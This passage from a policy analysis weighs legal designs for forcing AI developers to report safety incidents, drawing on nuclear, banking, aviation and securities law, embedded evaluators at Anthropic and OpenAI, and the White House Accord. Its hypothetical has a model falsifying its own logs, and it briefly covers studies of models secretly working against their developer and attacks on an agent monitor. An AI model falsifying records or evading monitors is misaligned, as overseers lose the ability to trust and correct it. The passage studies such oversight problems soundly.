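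British money-laundering law goes further and makes it a crime not to report. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, an employee of a bank or other regulated business who suspects money laundering must tell the firm's nominated officer or the National Crime Agency. A nominated officer who finds grounds for suspicion must report to the Agency as soon as practicable or face up to five years in prison. A chief executive who forbids the report is asking her to commit a crime and has no power to overrule her. The Act protects her from claims that her report breached a duty of confidence, but if the firm dismisses her for reporting, she has to rely on Britain's general whistleblowing law.

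A similar law could require AI engineers to take suspected incidents to one officer, who would be personally responsible for telling the state. An engineer told to keep an incident within her team would then have a legal reason to ignore the instruction. The officer would be in a harder position than her counterpart at a bank, because banks mostly report their customers and she would be reporting her own employer.

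American law requires senior people in the nuclear industry to report on their own companies. Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, 10 CFR Part 21, apply to firms that build, own, run or supply parts for nuclear facilities. The duty falls on each director and "responsible officer", meaning an executive with authority over the relevant work. If she obtains information reasonably indicating a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, she must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, unless she knows that the Commission already has adequate information. She must give initial notice within two days and written notice within 30. She may ask a colleague to send the notice but remains responsible for it.

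The rule also makes it hard for senior people to stay unaware of defects. A company must normally evaluate a suspected defect within 60 days of discovering it, or send the Commission an interim report. If the evaluation confirms the problem, staff have five working days to tell a director or responsible officer.

A board cannot release its members from this duty by voting not to report. Any director who knowingly and consciously withholds the notice faces a personal fine that can exceed $300,000. The rule gives directors no special protection from losing their seats, although federal law forbids nuclear employers to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns.

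The nuclear rule would be the best model for regulating AI developers, because it can punish the executive who hides an incident as well as her company. Under a rule like Part 21, Larkfield's chief executive would have owed the report herself, and her email would be evidence that she knowingly withheld it. To hide the incident, she would also have needed every director who knew about the false logs to stay silent. But the rule would not stop her from relying on lawyers who read the definition of an incident narrowly, because a director who honestly believes an event is not reportable is not knowingly withholding a report.

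Illinois has already taken a small step towards a named officer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to give the state the name of a contact for official inquiries. The legislature could make the same person responsible for reporting incidents and protect her as the GDPR protects a data protection officer.

### Auditors and evaluators from outside the company

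Outsiders can defeat an order to stay silent only if they can find out about the incident and are free to tell someone. The outside observers that AI laws and companies have introduced or proposed differ in what they can see and how freely they can disclose it.

| Observer | Must or may it tell a regulator? | Who pays | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | No duty; the developer sends the state a redacted report | The developer, whatever the result | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
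| Certifying body under California's SB 813, as introduced | Would send the state a general report each year | Probably the developers it certifies | What its state-approved plan requires developers to disclose |
| METR at Anthropic | No duty; may publish, subject to redactions | METR takes no payment | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see, with exceptions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | No duty; may publish, subject to redactions | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
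| Auditor under the White House Accord | No duty; reports to a committee of the company's board | Left open | Left open |

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer may protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises and by restricting note-taking and copying.

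Law firms disagree about whether this audit covers incident reports. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations generally. DLA Piper (2026) reads it as limited to the section on safety frameworks. The statute's wording favours DLA Piper's reading, because it refers to compliance with "this Section", and the duty to report incidents is in a different section.

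However, another part of the Act suggests that legislators intended the broader audit. Developers may follow a federal standard instead of Illinois's only if the federal standard requires audits of incident reporting "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, those required by this Act". That condition makes little sense if Illinois requires no such audit.

Even on the narrow reading, an auditor might well discover a hidden incident. The auditor must check whether the developer followed its published framework, which covers its response to critical safety incidents, and whether the senior staff responsible have enough power to do their jobs. At Larkfield, a competent auditor would probably ask for messages about the false logs and find the chief executive's email.

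The state might still learn little from the audit. Larkfield would receive the audit report first and have 30 days to publish it and send officials a copy, with redactions. The Act does not require the auditor to contact the state, and Larkfield's confidentiality terms might forbid it. The audit is also annual, so the report could arrive a year after an incident that the law required Larkfield to report within 72 hours.

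As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would report annually to the Attorney General and the legislature, and would withdraw certification from models that no longer met its requirements. AB 1405, also introduced that year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, let the public report an auditor's misconduct, and limit auditors' freedom to take jobs with companies they had recently audited. As introduced, neither bill would require an auditor to report a particular incident to Cal OES.

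### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. These evaluators could see an incident much sooner than an annual auditor would.

Anthropic began with the non-profit METR, giving six of its employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question these without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's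 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR says in its *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

The evaluators are not allowed to see customer data, details of the models' architecture or legally privileged information. The exception for privileged information could keep them from learning why Anthropic decided not to report an incident.

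Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators on the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, which it will pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

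Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator, so the regulator knows what they know. A bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave. American law also lets a bank show its regulators privileged documents without giving up the privilege against anyone else. A similar rule for AI developers would remove one of the better reasons their lawyers have for withholding documents.

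OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

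Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it would make an order to stay silent hard to expose. If Larkfield's chief executive had given her order by phone, an evaluator working under these terms could hear about it from the engineer but be unable to publish it.

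Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. California's whistleblower laws do not usually protect disclosures to outside evaluators.

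Evaluators can expose weaknesses that a company has missed. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Such tests make it harder for a manager to avoid detecting incidents by leaving a poor monitor in place, but they do not show whether the company reported the incidents it did detect. Checking that requires reading records and interviewing staff.

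Outside evaluators' work depends on the company's continued consent. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators said that without uniform rules they had far less bargaining power than the companies they assess. Even a body with the right to demand scrutiny may not use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can order an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it had not done so, although Anthropic had redacted one incident.

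### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess both. An independent board committee oversees the controls and receives the reports.

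Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair, because a company that chooses its auditor, decides what the auditor sees and can replace it next year has considerable influence over the result.

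A board committee would make concealment somewhat harder, because a chief executive cannot easily give orders to the independent directors who supervise her. If Larkfield's committee learned of the false logs, it could instruct her to report them, and shareholders might sue its members if they ignored the warning. But nobody in this arrangement has to tell a regulator about the logs, so the state would still not know if the directors also preferred to wait until after the launch.

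Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act requires a listed company's auditor to report a serious illegal act to the SEC if the board fails to do so. An auditor who finds such an act must first report it to the board if management does not deal with it. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor does not receive the copy in time, it must send its own report to the SEC within another business day, even if it resigns. Investors cannot sue the auditor over the contents of that report.

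Illinois could add a similar rule to its audit, and California could apply one to embedded evaluators. An evaluator who found a reportable incident would ask the company for proof that it had filed a report, and would notify the state if none arrived. The company could still report first. Some developers might respond by giving evaluators less access, so the law would also have to guarantee that access.

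### What an authority can discover for itself

**Victims and the public** can report incidents that affect people outside the company. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July attack itself. To show how much overlapping sources can add, Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that the US aviation regulator received reports of 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added information to another 7% that somebody else had already filed.

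Victims of AI incidents are less able to report them. A flight crew will notice a bird strike, but a hacked organisation may not notice the intrusion or know whose agent was responsible. Nobody outside Larkfield could have reported the false logs, because no outsider saw them. Officials in Illinois, like those in California, do not have to review reports from the public. A short report from the public could still be enough for an official to ask the developer whether it knew about the incident.

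**A subpoena**, such as the one the California Department of Justice served on OpenAI, can recover much more. California's Attorney General can demand documents, put written questions to a company and examine witnesses under oath before filing a lawsuit. If Larkfield received such a subpoena, it would have to hand over the chief executive's email. If she had given the order by phone, investigators could question everyone on the call under oath, and anyone who lied would risk prosecution for perjury.

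In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the US Supreme Court said that an American agency may investigate a company without proof of wrongdoing, simply to satisfy itself that the company is obeying the law. But officials rarely ask about an incident they have never heard of. California could address this by regularly asking every large frontier developer to list, under oath, the events that its staff had considered reporting as critical safety incidents but had not reported, with a reason for each. This would expose narrow readings of that term as well as direct orders to stay silent.

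Companies can delay a subpoena by negotiating over its scope or claiming privilege, as California's dispute with OpenAI shows. Evidence may disappear during the delay. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the EU AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may be too short if an attack on an AI agent develops gradually. An investigator who arrived in the seventh month might find that the company had lawfully deleted the logs, so an early demand to preserve records is valuable. The 15 states that sent OpenAI such a demand also told the company to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

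**The EU's AI Office** can examine a provider's models as well as its records. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the Office, may request a provider's safety documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. A panel of scientists can alert the Office to a model they suspect is dangerous, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider.

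Testing the model could reveal what a suppressed report had contained, even if the logs were gone. If Larkfield's model still existed, experts could put it in a similar environment and see whether it falsified its records again. Testing would not show who had decided to hide the problem, and it might find nothing if Larkfield had retrained the model. Article 91 requests go to the provider, so the company's managers and lawyers would normally control the answers. California's power to question individual employees is better suited to finding out who gave an order.

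### Whether punishment makes people hide their mistakes

Personal liability could make concealment worse, because an engineer who expects to be punished after a report may hide her own mistake. Wei and Heim note that people in other industries commonly say they don't report incidents because of legal uncertainty and fear of liability. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of lawsuits.

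Liability can also make people report too much. Britain's National Crime Agency received about 860,000 reports of suspicious activity in the year to March 2023. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had found in 2019 that many such reports were poor, partly because people filed them to protect themselves from prosecution. An AI safety officer who faced five years in prison for missing an incident might send Cal OES every strange log entry.

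European aviation law combines a personal duty to report with protection for honest mistakes. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and others must report significant safety risks within 72 hours, usually through their employer's system. The employer must tell the authority within 72 hours of learning of the event. The employer must also appoint somebody to handle the reports independently.

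The Regulation bars an employer from punishing staff on the basis of what they or their colleagues reported. Subject to national criminal law, the authorities may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only because somebody reported it. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure to take care. The Regulation calls this approach "just culture".

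The United States also has a voluntary system for reporting mistakes and near misses, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it so that crews do not have to send these reports to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

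Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a single system rarely works both for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible, because people who fear fines do not volunteer information. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while bodies that cannot punish anyone tend to run the voluntary ones.

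AI reporting could adopt the same division. Developers would report serious incidents to Cal OES, and anyone who knowingly hid one would be liable. Near misses could go to a separate body with no power to fine, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Bills in Congress have proposed a voluntary reporting system there.

The aviation model may not transfer well to AI, though. The Federal Railroad Administration copied it, again with NASA running it, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate more readily, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Copying the FAA's close relationship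 with airlines could also be risky, because a regulator that depends on companies' goodwill may start to serve their interests.

Anonymity would be harder to provide as well. NASA can disguise one pilot among many thousands, but only a few companies train frontier models, and a useful description of an incident might identify the company and even the team. Immunity from the regulator, which may save a pilot's licence when she reports a mistake, would also help an AI engineer less, because she has no licence to lose and mainly fears her employer. The European ban on punishment by employers would help her more than the American promise of leniency from the regulator.

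Wei and Heim's comparison of nine industries cannot show how well any of these systems would withstand an order to stay silent. They chose their examples to illustrate different designs, did not weigh the drawbacks of reporting against its benefits, and left out whistleblowing. Their evidence is more useful for deciding which reports to keep separate than for predicting how many a company would suppress.

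Liability may encourage concealment or excessive reporting, which is a good reason to limit it to people who knowingly hide an incident, as the American nuclear rule does. An officer who investigated an event, honestly concluded that it was not reportable and recorded her reasons should face no penalty, even if a court later disagreed. She would then have less reason to report every odd result to the state.

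Suppose the Larkfield engineer had caused the problem herself by mistakenly giving the model permission to edit its own logs. Under a rule modelled on European aviation, she could report this on 1 March without Larkfield punishing her for the mistake. The rule would not protect the chief executive, because she knew about the false logs when she told everyone not to contact the state.
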